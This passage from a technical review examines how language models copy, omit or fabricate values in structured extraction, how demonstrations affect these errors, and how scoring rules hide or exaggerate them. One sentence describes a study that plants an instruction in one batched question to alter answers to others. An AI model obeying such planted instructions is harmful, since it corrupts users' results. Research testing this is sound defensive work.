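ChatGPT failed to carry over about 28% of the values that the booking system had mentioned and the user had accepted. In the Autumn House example, which comes from this study, the user accepted the recommended hotel and asked for a reservation for eight people, but ChatGPT left the hotel's name empty. The prompt had no instructions for handling values from the system's messages, so the researchers thought clearer instructions might help.

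ChatGPT also had trouble when a user referred back to something without naming it. It usually recognized that "the restaurant" meant one from earlier in the conversation, but in about 23% of the cases it recognized, it did not identify which one. In one conversation it gave "restaurant" and "hotel" as the two ends of a taxi ride, while the gold answer gave the names of both places.

ChatGPT rarely made the opposite error. In 0.2% of the conversations, it tried to return the whole dialogue state after every exchange. In one, the user asked for a museum and then said that it should be in the center of town. ChatGPT returned both facts the second time, although only the location was new. This does no harm if the user still wants a museum, but if the user had since switched to a park, returning the old value as an update could overwrite the new one. The rates of the two errors are not directly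 comparable, because the 0.2% is a share of conversations and the other rate is a share of values. The 0.2% also counts only attempts to return the whole state, so it would miss a single outdated value.

Heck and colleagues also report that ChatGPT often hallucinated slots, but most of these slots contained no made-up facts. For example, after the system gave a hotel's address and the user said goodbye, ChatGPT recorded the address and postcode. Both were correct, but the benchmark has no slots for them. As in the email study, the error category's name doesn't indicate where the value came from.

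Newer models can still pick up errors from earlier in a chat, including their own. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares models' answers when the prompt contains the full conversation with their answers when their previous replies are removed. It found cases where a mistake or an invented detail in one reply carried over into the next, even with GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 helped find these cases and people checked them, but they are examples and don't show how often this happens. A developer who extracts records from many emails in one long chat could have the same problem, because each finished record becomes context for the next email.

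### Few counts from extraction itself

Google's *Introducing LangExtract* presents a library that extracts records using a prompt and a few examples. The library's documentation warns that models may occasionally extract content from the examples instead of the input, but gives no rate. The library marks any extraction that it cannot find in the source text, so that a program can discard it.

Research papers rarely give a rate of copying either, partly because of how they classify errors. *C-ICL* (2024), a study of few-shot extraction, counts names that are not in the test text, which puts copied and fabricated names in the same category. The email study did much the same. Wiest and colleagues report a single observation of copying in Llama 2, not a rate.

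Batch prompting puts several documents in one prompt to avoid repeating the instructions. Counts of how often values leak between those documents are just as scarce. *Efficient but Vulnerable* (2025) states that each answer should ideally depend only on its own question. It tests the effect of deliberately planting an instruction in one question to change the answers to the others, which differs from values leaking by accident.

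*When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on business and medical documents with planted errors. The model found 18 of 30 errors when the documents came in batches of three and seven, but only 4 of 144 in batches of eight, where it reported other items instead. Batch size alone probably does not explain the drop, since the model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven, which was only one document smaller. These figures measure missed errors, not how many of the other items came from a neighboring document.

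### Changing a name in the demonstration

One experiment could separate copied values from fabricated ones. For instance, a demonstration in the email study contains the name Ernesto. A researcher would replace it with a name that appears nowhere else in the prompt, such as Matteo, in both the demonstration's email and its filled template, changing nothing else. The model would then process the same emails with both versions of the prompt.

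| Output with Ernesto in the demonstration | Output with Matteo | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ernesto | Matteo | Copied from the demonstration |
| Ernesto | Ernesto | From the model's training or elsewhere in the prompt |
| Another unsupported name | The same name | Not copied from the changed part |
| Ernesto | Empty slot | Unclear, and worth repeating with other names |

Some models give different answers to the same prompt, so the researcher should also run each version several times. Otherwise, a random change could look like an effect of the name.

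Some of the emails should have no value for the slot, because a model may copy a name only when it finds nothing better in the text. There also need to be enough cases to detect a rare error. If a model copied no names into 300 empty slots, its true copying rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

The same method works for other parts of the prompt. Changing a name in an earlier message would show whether the model copies values from the conversation, and changing one in a neighboring document would show whether it copies between documents in a batch. If Rika appears in JD's thread or in a demonstration, that would be a good name to change.

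Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *ChatIE* (2023) replaced the names in its test sentences with others of the same type to check whether ChatGPT had seen the sentences in training. This tests memory of the training data, because the change is in the current input. Niu and colleagues changed the context and measured how much more likely the new word became, but they used general-knowledge questions. With an open model, a researcher could apply their measurement to a template and see whether "Matteo" becomes more likely in an empty slot even when the model does not write it.

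## Do more or better examples reduce the errors?

Demonstrations usually raise extraction scores, mostly by showing the model what the output should look like and what counts as an answer. There is much less evidence that they stop the model from inventing values. Poorly chosen demonstrations can lower its score.

### Genes, variants and diseases

Kodikara and Verspoor (2024), in *Lesser the Shots, Higher the Hallucinations*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo extract genes, genetic variants and diseases from scientific texts. The prompt contained 0, 1, 5 or 10 demonstrations, drawn at random from training data. It also contained guidelines on what to extract and a description of the output, a table with tab-separated columns. The researchers used three collections of texts:

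| Collection | Texts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| GenoVarDis | Spanish titles and abstracts, most of them translated from English | Find genes, variants and diseases |
| TBGA | Short English passages about a gene and a disease | Name the gene, the disease and the relation between them |
| Variome | English texts on inherited colorectal cancer | Find names and the relations between them |

A program then matched the output to the text in order, pairing the first mention of the gene PMP22 in the output with the first in the text, and the second with the second. Any output item without a match counted as a hallucination. The researchers called an item fabricated if it was nowhere in the text, and over-generated if the model listed it more often than the text mentions it. One text mentions PMP22 seven times, and the model listed it 34 more times than that.

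The Spanish instruction required one entry per mention, so the 34 extra entries are errors. But they don't add any false genes to a database, and a program that needs only the names could delete the repeats.

Hallucinations fell as the researchers added demonstrations. On GenoVarDis, nearly all the hallucinations were over-generated, although the Spanish prompt with no demonstrations produced a large number of fabrications. On TBGA, most were fabricated, and Variome had a mixture of both types.

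F1 followed a different pattern. On GenoVarDis and Variome, it was lowest with no demonstrations and highest with five to ten. On TBGA, it changed little and was highest with none. The two measures can diverge partly because the researchers discarded hallucinated items before scoring, so they do not count against F1.

With demonstrations, recall was higher than precision, so the model returned more wrong items than the number of correct items it missed. Without demonstrations, the opposite was true. Demonstrations made the model return more items overall, including more wrong ones.

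### What the study counted as fabricated

Kodikara and Verspoor inspected the fabricated items by hand and found five causes. Few of their examples are invented facts.

| What the model returned | Example | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The right words in a different letter case | "Carcinomas basocelulares", which the text has in lower case | Harmless for most purposes |
| The right words with something added | "dipeptidyl peptidase-4 inhibitor" for "dipeptidyl peptidase IV" | Partly fabricated, since it names a drug that blocks the enzyme |
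| Character positions in place of a name | "0-29" for a disease at positions 11 to 59 | Format error, with the wrong positions too |
| Words found nowhere in the text | "NA" as the disease linked to the gene SIVA | Probably a blank |
| Output in the wrong structure | None given | Format error |

The researchers call the "NA" answer a complete fabrication. According to the passage, the role of SIVA in tumorigenesis, the formation of tumors, remains unclear. The passage names no particular disease, so "NA" is reasonable in the disease column. TBGA itself uses "NA" to label a gene and disease with no real association, as in about three quarters of its test cases, so the model's answer may be the right label in the wrong column.

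The character positions appeared mainly on GenoVarDis when the prompt had no demonstrations, and they probably account for many of the fabrications under the Spanish prompt. A single demonstration shows that the answer should be a name, so much of the improvement there may come from fewer format errors. The paper's title suggests that examples make a model invent less, but Kodikara and Verspoor counted too many other kinds of error as fabrication to establish that.

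### From five demonstrations to 500

Recent models accept much longer prompts. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave seven models up to 500 demonstrations and asked them to mark names in short texts. The table gives GPT-4o's precision and recall on two of the study's four datasets, with randomly chosen demonstrations.

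| Demonstrations | Restaurants: precision | Restaurants: recall | Social media: precision | Social media: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.394 | 0.610 |
| 5 | 0.648 | 0.686 | 0.456 | 0.613 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.743 | 0.511 | 0.591 |
| 500 | 0.765 | 0.825 | 0.533 | 0.625 |

The first five demonstrations mainly helped GPT-4o find names it had been missing in the restaurant texts, but in social media posts they mainly stopped it from marking things that the annotators had not. Recall on the posts barely changed, and the share of marked names that were wrong fell only from about six in ten with no demonstrations to almost half with 500.

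Few of these wrong names can be fabrications, because the model had to repeat each sentence unchanged and put tags around the names. Most must be ordinary words marked as names, names of the wrong type, or names with a word too many or too few. Demonstrations help with these because they show which words the annotators tagged and with which type.

Choosing demonstrations similar to each test sentence helped most when the prompt contained few demonstrations. With five, GPT-4o's F1 on the restaurant texts was 0.667 for random demonstrations and 0.730 for similar ones. With 500, the scores were 0.794 and 0.796. Searching for similar sentences requires a large labeled collection, whereas a developer who picks at random has to label only the sentences in the prompt.

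Zhang and colleagues also tried demonstrations of mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 first marked names in texts from five subject areas. With 100 ordinary demonstrations in the prompt, its average F1 was 0.794, compared with 0.622 with none. It then reviewed its own work in three passes, one to remove wrong names, one to add missed names and one to correct the types. The prompt for each pass showed examples containing only the kind of error that pass was meant to fix, along with corrected versions. The three passes raised F1 to about 0.82, while a single pass for all three kinds of error reached 0.805.

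### Three demonstrations, chosen twenty ways

Results for smaller models are less consistent. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, tested 136 combinations of model, document type, text source and prompt on extracting pairs of field names and values from forms and receipts. Two of the five models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, were also tested with one, two or three demonstrations. The table shows the share of pairs in the gold answers for which a model got both the field name and the value exactly right when given clean text.

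| Documents | Model | No demonstrations | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Forms | Llama 3 8B | 0.303 | 0.525 | 0.547 | 0.545 |
| Receipts, four fields | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.762 | 0.768 |
| Receipts, four fields | Llama 3 8B | 0.387 | 0.713 | 0.793 | 0.786 |
| Receipts, itemized | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.874 | 0.895 | 0.893 | 0.876 |
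| Receipts, itemized | Llama 3 8B | 0.738 | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.817 |

Llama improved a lot with the first demonstration and did best with two. Qwen improved little on the forms, and on itemized receipts its performance had almost returned to its starting level by the third demonstration.

Llama's largest gain probably came from having an example of how to write the JSON and had little to do with reading receipts. With no demonstrations, it returned only 65% of the field names on the four-field receipts, although the prompt listed all four. With one demonstration, it returned 99.8%. The scoring treats output that a program cannot parse as empty, so field names in malformed JSON would count as missing.

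Anvari then kept the number of demonstrations at three and changed only which forms they came from. Anvari ranked the training forms by complexity, using a formula based on eight measures such as the number of fields and the length of the values. Anvari used this ranking to build 20 sets with no form in common, five for each of four ways of choosing, and fixed them before running either model. The table gives the average score on forms, this time with partial credit for values that are nearly right.

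| Demonstrations | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.552 | 0.359 |
| Three simple forms | 0.515 | 0.553 |
| Three forms of middling complexity | 0.579 | 0.583 |
| Three complex forms | 0.551 | 0.570 |
| One of each | 0.544 | 0.582 |

Llama did much better with any of these sets than with no demonstrations. Only the middling forms raised Qwen's average, and simple ones lowered it. Qwen's score still ranged from 0.537 to 0.618 across the five middling sets, so some of them were worse than no demonstrations. A researcher who tried only one set could have concluded either that demonstrations help Qwen or that they harm it. The genetics study also drew its demonstrations at random, so chance may have affected its small differences on TBGA.

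Long demonstrations can leave too little room in the prompt for the full input text. One set of complex demonstration forms took up so much of Qwen's prompt that all 47 test forms were truncated, and Anvari left that set out of the averages.

Anvari warns against treating any of these scores as hallucination rates. They measure how much of the gold answer a model recovered, and an extra field doesn't lower them, whether the model fabricated it or correctly extracted something the annotators had not labeled. A wrong value in an expected field lowers the score whether it was fabricated or misread. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the demonstrations made either model fabricate more or less.

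### Choosing examples for each conversation

Pyun, Park and Jo (2025), in *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples*, counted additions and omissions separately. They tracked dialogue state in booking conversations, as in the Autumn House example. They defined a miss as a value in the gold answer that the model left out, and a hallucination as a value the model gave that was not in the gold answer. A value that the model took from the conversation but misunderstood therefore counts as a hallucination.

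One experiment tested gpt-3.5-turbo, two sizes of Llama 3, and RefPyDST, an earlier system running on the smaller Llama. Hallucinations were generally more common than misses when the prompt had no examples, but with ten examples, misses were more common for every model except gpt-3.5-turbo. RefPyDST selected its own examples, while the other three models were given random ones.

This exception agrees with the genetics study, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo also added more wrong items than it missed correct ones once it had demonstrations. Adding too much may have been a trait of that model, and later models may respond differently. Pyun and colleagues also noticed that with three examples instead of ten, the smaller Llama began some conversations by marking every slot "dontcare", which means that the user has no preference, when the user had not said anything yet.

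RefPyDST finds its examples with a search program. Its developers trained that program on examples they had scored one at a time, by how closely each one's record matched that of the conversation at hand. Pyun and colleagues wanted examples that work well together, so they built a search method in four steps:

1. For each training conversation, they collected 100 others that were similar in wording or meaning.
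2. They put these into the prompt in random groups of ten and checked whether the model got every value right.
3. Every example in a successful group earned one point. Each example took part in three groups, so 30 runs were enough to score all 100.
4. They trained a search program to find high-scoring examples for new conversations.

The new method raised the share of fully correct answers by 5 to 6 percentage points. The share rose from 58.0% to 64.2% for gpt-3.5-turbo and from 55.5% to 61.8% for the smaller Llama. When the researchers used the correct answers to choose the examples, which is impossible in practice, the smaller Llama reached 82.7%. The training data therefore contains far better examples than the search program finds.

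Most of the benefit comes from using relevant examples instead of random ones. On a second set of conversations, the smaller Llama got 37.3% of the updates right with random examples, 53.2% with RefPyDST's and 54.4% with the new method's.

In one case, the user wants a taxi "from the gallery to the restaurant", having mentioned both by name earlier. In the example chosen for this input, another user wants a taxi from a restaurant to a hotel, and the correct record gives the names of both. The example shows that the record should contain the restaurant's name rather than "the restaurant", which ChatGPT once entered as a taxi destination in the study by Heck and colleagues. Pyun and colleagues also report fewer mistakes with user confirmations. However, an example this close to the input may also lead a model to copy its names, and Pyun and colleagues' error categories do not separate copied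 values from other hallucinations.

### Models that reason before answering

Newer models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, and worked examples can make them less accurate. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested such models on contest mathematics, using full worked solutions as examples. One example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses were smaller on science questions. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples no longer improved strong models' mathematical reasoning and served mainly to align the format of the answer.

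Neither result transfers directly to extraction, where a demonstration usually pairs a text with a filled template and includes no reasoning. Current models can also learn from examples when they answer without reasoning first. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra correctly worked out positions in a network of fruit names more than 80% of the time when it had 32 demonstrations and its reasoning was switched off.

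*Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* (Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for extracting data from 532 breast cancer reports. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on HER2, a protein whose status affects treatment, had a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 83% both with no demonstrations and with several. The interval was 94% to 97% when the prompt had no demonstrations but instructed the model to find the evidence step by step. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did slightly worse with demonstrations than without them on two other fields.

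The comparison has some flaws. The prompts with demonstrations asked for two extra fields, and GPT-4.1 nano's results were identical with and without demonstrations on every field, which is suspicious. The published intervals for GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, cover only prompts without demonstrations. Jain and colleagues also did not measure hallucinations directly.

The full-sized GPT-5 gave a much clearer result. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) asked it for the German billing codes for each of 100 brain operations. They counted a code as hallucinated if it did not exist or if the model had attached it to the wrong content.

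| Material added to the prompt | Reports coded correctly | Hallucinated codes | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 | 132 |
| The official code catalogue | 44 | 51 | 78 |
| Example phrases with their codes | 70 | 2 | 35 |
| Written coding rules | 79 | 8 | 21 |
| All three | 86 | 6 | 14 |

The example phrases came from 50 other operations. They almost eliminated the hallucinated codes but left more mistakes overall than the rules did. The difference in hallucinations, 2 with the phrases and 8 with the rules, could be due to chance.

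This is the largest drop in hallucinations in any of these studies, but it depends on the task. A surgeon's report describes what happened but does not contain the codes, so the model had to get them from its training or from the added material. The phrases supplied the codes, and copying from them was correct. Copying would not work for the time of a meeting, because an example from another email cannot supply it.

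### Which errors examples remove and which they add

Examples are most dependable at reducing format errors, and one is sometimes enough, although an enforced schema prevents these errors more reliably. Examples also help when a model has misunderstood what to extract. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* reports that, without examples, the model misunderstood what counted as surgery, compression wraps, a pneumatic pump or an injury that had caused the condition. The researchers had to add examples or reword the prompt for those four variables.

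Misunderstandings of this sort may now matter more than fabrication. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) tested three recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, on reports about cyberattacks. For each model, at least 99.7% of the software flaws it wrongly listed were mentioned in the report, but not as flaws used in the attack. A useful demonstration for that task would pair a report that mentions several flaws with an answer that lists only the ones the attackers used, so that the model doesn't learn to list every flaw mentioned.

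Similarly, demonstrations that fill every slot may encourage a model to fill every slot, even when the text has no value for one. The model can also copy names, dates and places from the demonstrations by mistake. Adding empty demonstrations can help, but it may also lead the model to leave slots blank when the text does have a value, as with GPT-3 and the disease names.

A developer could instead give the demonstrations the same share of empty slots as the real documents. Srivastava, Pati and Yao saw gains from adding many empty cases to a model's training data, which suggests that the mix matters, but none of the studies above tests whether the same approach works in a prompt.

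## How much of the measured error comes from the scoring?

Much of the measured error comes from the scoring when a value has to match the annotators' wording exactly. When people re-examined relations from GPT-3 that had been marked wrong, they accepted about half of them. Scoring by meaning also closed most of the gap between GPT-4o and fine-tuned models at filling event slots. Invented values are errors under any reasonable scoring rule, but some common rules don't count them because they leave out the slots that should be blank.

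### Why exact match suits taggers

A tagger marks words in the text, so a scoring program can compare where each marked passage starts and ends with the boundaries the annotators chose. A prompted generative model writes its own answer and has been given few examples, if any, of where annotators draw those boundaries.

*Beyond Exact Match* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a text about Hong Kong. According to the text, walking east along a ferry terminal concourse leads to the Promenade, also known as the past Kowloon-Canton Railway Terminus.

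| Slot | Gold answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | east on the Star Ferry terminal concourse | east |
| Path | None | on the Star Ferry terminal concourse |
| Goal | Promenade | the past Kowloon-Canton Railway Terminus |

All three answers are reasonable, but the model's F1 under exact match is 0. The scoring program counts each rewording as two errors, once as a wrong value in the output and once as a missing gold value.

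### People re-judge GPT-3's errors

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023), in *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, measured how often exact-match scoring is wrong. They prompted text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, with 12 demonstrations and had it extract drugs and their side effects from medical reports, and relations such as who works for whom from news sentences.

A program compared the output with the gold answers, and nine workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then examined the apparent errors. For a false positive, they decided whether the relation could reasonably be derived from the text. For a false negative, a gold relation that the model had apparently missed, they decided whether it could be inferred from the model's output. Three workers judged each case, and the researchers changed the program's scoring of a case only if all three agreed.

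| Dataset | False positives that proved correct | False negatives that proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects | 108 of 209 (52%) | 136 of 417 (33%) |
| News | 92 of 183 (50%) | 56 of 152 (37%) |

One news sentence mentions U.S. Ambassador Vernon A. Walters. The gold answer is that he lives in the U.S., while GPT-3's output was that he works for it. The text supports GPT-3's output better, since an ambassador normally lives abroad.

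With these corrections, GPT-3 scored an F1 of 0.765 on the news sentences and 0.827 on the side effects. REBEL, the best earlier fine-tuned model in the comparison, scored 0.754 and 0.822. Wadhwa and colleagues do not give GPT-3's F1 under exact match, but their counts for the news sentences imply roughly 0.58, if the counts and the published scores describe the same outputs. Re-judging would then have moved GPT-3 from far behind REBEL to slightly ahead of it.

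That comparison favors GPT-3, because the scores for REBEL came from earlier work and the researchers don't mention re-judging its output. Re-judging would probably raise the scores of fine-tuned models too, since the workers also accepted 37% of the supposed false positives from Flan-T5, a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on New York Times articles. The workers reviewed only apparent errors, so their verdicts could only raise a score.

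They could also be too generous. In one case, they accepted a relation that, read literally, makes Turkey an administrative division of a country called Europe. The sentence was about people in Turkey who had lost hope of joining Europe.

### Soft matching and scoring by meaning

Re-judging by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for less strict automatic rules. Han, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, noticed that ChatGPT often returned a slightly longer phrase than the annotators had marked, such as "The University of Michigan" for "University of Michigan". Their soft-matching rule accepts an answer if one phrase contains the other and their similarity is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives ChatGPT's F1 without demonstrations on three of the 12 tasks they rescored.

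| Task | Exact match | Soft matching | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions about laptop features | 0.576 | 0.721 | 0.822 |
| Names in news | 0.601 | 0.621 | 0.946 |
| Event arguments | 0.251 | 0.346 | 0.735 |

Soft matching closed more than half of the gap for opinions, about a fifth for event arguments and very little for names. The fine-tuned scores come from exact match, so the true gaps may be wider than the last two columns show.

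The rule is also a crude test of whether two phrases mean the same thing. It rejects "Shelley's office" for "your office" because neither phrase contains the other. Applied literally, it would accept "Room 52" for "Room 5".

Lu and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead. GPT-4o read the text, the gold answers and the predictions, and decided which predictions were correct and which gold answers the model had found. They applied the same judge to prompted and fine-tuned models, which makes for a fairer comparison. These are the F1 scores for event arguments:

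| Model | Preparation | Exact match | Judged by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIE | Fine-tuned | 0.678 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | No demonstrations | 0.159 | 0.779 |
| GPT-3.5 | No demonstrations | 0.103 | 0.635 |

GPT-4o's gap with PAIE shrank from 0.52 to 0.10, and GPT-3.5's shrank from 0.58 to 0.24. Most of GPT-4o's apparent disadvantage therefore came from the scoring, but GPT-3.5 was still well behind PAIE.

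The judge also makes mistakes. To test it, three people assessed a sample of extractions that had failed exact match. They accepted about 69% of the predicted arguments, a figure inferred from their low rate of agreement with exact match. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts on 85% of those arguments, while agreement among people was 94%. In the table above, GPT-4o was also judging its own answers, and it might favor its own phrasing.

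Rescoring raised prompted models' scores more for arguments, which average 2.5 words in these datasets, than for triggers, which average 1.2. A model's answer is more likely to differ from the annotators' when the phrase is longer. The email study had already allowed for this by accepting partial matches for its long arguments.

### One record, four scores

The invented email from earlier says, "Please join us on Tuesday in Room 5 to discuss the budget." Suppose a model returns Tuesday, Room 5, "budget review" and a time of 10:00. The date and place are right, the agenda is worded differently, and the time is fabricated. The table shows the scores for this record and for an otherwise identical one with the time left blank. A correct blank earns a full point if the scoring rule covers that field.

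| Scoring rule | Invented time | Blank time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, all four fields | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Word overlap, all four fields | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Exact match, only the three fields with gold values | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Word overlap, only those three fields | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Word-overlap scoring calculates an F1 from the words in each value. With the article removed, "the budget" becomes "budget", which is one of the two words in "budget review", so precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. The average over the four fields of the first record is (1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0) / 4 = 0.67.

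Exact match over three fields also gives that record 0.67, but for a different reason. It gives no credit for the agenda and ignores the time, so the model could enter any time without losing points. Leaving blank fields out of the score hides such fabrications. That choice is independent of whether the benchmark uses lenient matching, which accepts reworded values.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) has a main score for the share of gold values that the output matches exactly and a softer one, called faithfulness, for the average word overlap. Both scores cover only the fields in the gold answer. Inventing a value for a field the gold answer leaves out therefore lowers neither score, although the benchmark's separate checks on the record's structure may catch it.

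Word overlap also gives very different errors the same score. "Room 12" for "Room 5" scores 0.5, as does "Shelley's office" for "your office", although only the first names the wrong room. "United States" for "American" scores 0 because they share no words. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a model writes "American country music artist" where the source supports only "country music artist". Despite the unsupported word, the overlap is still 0.86.

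A better approach is to choose a rule for each field. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* lets a schema specify exact match for an identifier, a small tolerance for an amount of money, and a comparison of meaning for a name or free text. In the meeting record, the date, time and room would need to match exactly, and a language model would judge the agenda. If the model accepted "budget review", the record with the invented time would score 0.75, with the time as its only error.

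### Lists, blanks and missing output

Singh and colleagues score lists by comparing items by position, so a model that returns the right names in the wrong order gets no credit for the names that moved. They defend this for receipts and speaker turns, where order is part of the content, but it makes less sense for a list of people invited to a meeting.

Comparing by position can also distort how much error a fabrication adds, depending on where it appears. Suppose a model lists ten guests correctly but adds an invented one at the top. Every real name moves down a place, and all ten count as wrong. If the invented name comes at the end, the ten real ones still match and the main formula does not count the extra one.

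*VAREX* (2026), a benchmark of forms, avoids this by using the Hungarian algorithm to pair the items in whichever way gives the most agreement. So does LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, which is unrelated to Contextual AI's benchmark of the same name. In the LlamaIndex benchmark, a missing record lowers recall and an extra one lowers precision, wherever it appears in the list.

The treatment of blanks can change a score even more. LlamaIndex treats a missing key as null and gives credit for every correct null. On a form with 100 fields, 80 of them blank, a model that gets all 20 values right but invents values for ten of the blanks would get credit for 90 fields. A model that returns an empty record would get credit for 80.

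| Scoring rule | Ten invented values | Empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for every correct field, including blanks | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| F1 over values only | 0.80 | 0 |
| Only the 20 fields with gold values | 1.00 | 0 |

The first rule penalizes invented values but gives a high score to a model that extracts nothing. The last rule gives a perfect score to the model that invents values. F1 over values separates the two models well, but a model that invented nothing and got a fifth of the values wrong could also score 0.80.

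Contextual AI distinguishes a null value from a missing key, since a missing key may only mean that the model skipped the field. *LLMStructBench* (2026) counts both as a missing value, but it also scores the keys separately and gives them a quarter of the weight in the overall score. A record with all the right keys and no correct values would therefore score at least 0.25.

The measured error also depends on how researchers score documents for which a model returns nothing usable. LlamaIndex gives them a zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned no output for 43 of its 370 documents, mostly because of limits on size or schema, and had an average F1 of 0.80. Without the zeros, the average would be about 0.90. The lower figure is more relevant to a company that needs all 370 records, but the difference comes from missing output rather than wrong values.

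### Errors in the gold answers

A model can also lose points because the gold answer is wrong or incomplete. Lu and colleagues cite a sentence about airstrikes on a country's military forces "and other strategic targets". The annotators marked the forces as a target but not the other targets, so a model that found both was marked down. The two main reasons exact match misjudged the models in that study were correct answers that the annotators had missed and phrases with a few words too many or too few.

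Newer benchmarks also have errors in their gold answers. In *VAREX*, none of the 18 vision models tested got a perfect score on any of 91 documents, about 5% of the total. *VAREX* attributes this largely to leftover errors in the gold answers. Singh and colleagues found and corrected errors in roughly 3% of sampled text records that people and a language model had already checked.

LlamaIndex's method for labeling real documents could also cause scoring errors. Several extraction systems process each document, and any value they all agree on becomes the provisional gold answer. The researchers chose systems from different model families because related systems share mistakes. If all the systems still filled a blank field with the same plausible value, the benchmark could count that fabrication as correct and mark a model wrong for correctly returning null.

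### Errors that remain under any rule

The same studies show that scoring does not account for all of the reported failures. About half of the GPT-3 outputs first scored as false positives were still judged to be errors on review, though a few may have remained only because overturning a verdict took three votes. When Wadhwa and colleagues later tested GPT-3 on 200 new Reuters headlines and had people judge the output directly, without insisting on particular words, its precision was 0.62. In the study by Lu and colleagues, 37% of the arguments that GPT-3.5 returned were still wrong when judged by meaning.

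Some outputs contain nothing that even a lenient scorer could mark correct. About 11% of GPT-3's outputs on the New York Times articles were invalid or empty, and ChatGPT returned invalid output for 25% of the sentences in one relation task tested by Han and colleagues. Other outputs put the right words in the wrong slot, which Lu and colleagues found to be the most frequent error after setting aside differences of wording.

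In a later version of their study, Han and colleagues sorted by hand 3,643 errors that GPT-4 made on four tasks when given no demonstrations. Only 38, about 1%, were fabrications, meaning phrases that did not occur in the text. In about a quarter of the errors, GPT-4 returned something from the text that the annotators had not marked, and some of those answers may have been correct.

This 1% does not apply to templates, because in those four tasks the model lists whatever it finds and has no empty slots to fill with guesses. In the email study, rewording explained only 8% of the sampled errors, so accepting every reworded answer as correct would leave 46 of the 50 errors.

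Scoring blank fields separately would reveal errors that an overall score hides. In the form with 80 blanks, the model that invented ten values filled 12.5% of the fields it should have left empty. Contextual AI's rules would label all ten as hallucinations. Someone would still have to check the document and the prompt, because a value in a blank field may be copied, misplaced, or correct but missed by the annotators.

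## How often do current models still make these errors?

Models released up to mid-2026 rarely break the format when the schema is small, but they still get many values wrong. In one benchmark, GPT-5.4's output was valid 99.3% of the time, but only about 80% of its values matched the gold answers, and 47% of its records were entirely correct. With very large schemas and long documents, some systems returned nothing and others stopped partway. The main benchmarks of 2026 do not count invented values separately, so it is harder to tell how often current models produce them.

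### Valid records with wrong values

Singh and colleagues tested 21 models for the Structured Output Benchmark, which they published in April 2026. Each prompt contains a text, a question and a schema, with no demonstrations. The texts come from Wikipedia, documents such as tables and old scans, and meetings. The researchers converted the page images to text beforehand and used human-written transcripts of the meetings, so errors in reading scans or recognizing speech have little effect on the scores.

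In one record, one passage calls Hal Ashby an American film director and another calls Ciro Ippolito an Italian film director. The model has to list both men with their nationalities and state whether the nationalities match. The table shows GPT-5.4's results for each kind of text.

| Source | Records | Average length in tokens | Valid output | Values right | Perfect records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
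| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | 919 | 99.97% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Documents | 209 | 527 | 92.0% | 54.6% | 10.1% |
| Meetings | 115 | 7,373 | 86.9% | 18.0% | Under 1% |

Wikipedia passages account for 93% of the weight in the overall figures of 99.3% and 80%, so those figures hardly reflect the other two kinds of text. The share of perfect records is much lower than the share of correct values because a record with even one wrong value isn't perfect. If a record has four values, each with an independent 80% chance of being correct, all four are correct only 41% of the time.

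Some of the wrong values differ from the gold answer only in wording, such as "First of December" for "December 1st". The schema for the two directors also requires a free-text explanation of the reasoning. A model is very unlikely to word it exactly as the annotators did, so it could get every fact right and still not produce a perfect record. Singh and colleagues do not report how many schemas have a field like this.

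Other errors are real, as when speakers in one meeting set a product's target market at ages 15 to 35 and a model returned "25 to 35". The benchmark does not count real and harmless errors separately, so GPT-5.4's true error rate on the Wikipedia passages is probably below the measured 17.5%.

The meeting scores call for even more caution because they don't show how often a model would get a date or a name from a meeting wrong. A typical question asks for the key decisions and who has to do what, so the answer is closer to a summary than to values copied from the text. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 23.7% of the values exactly and scored 46.4% with credit for shared words.

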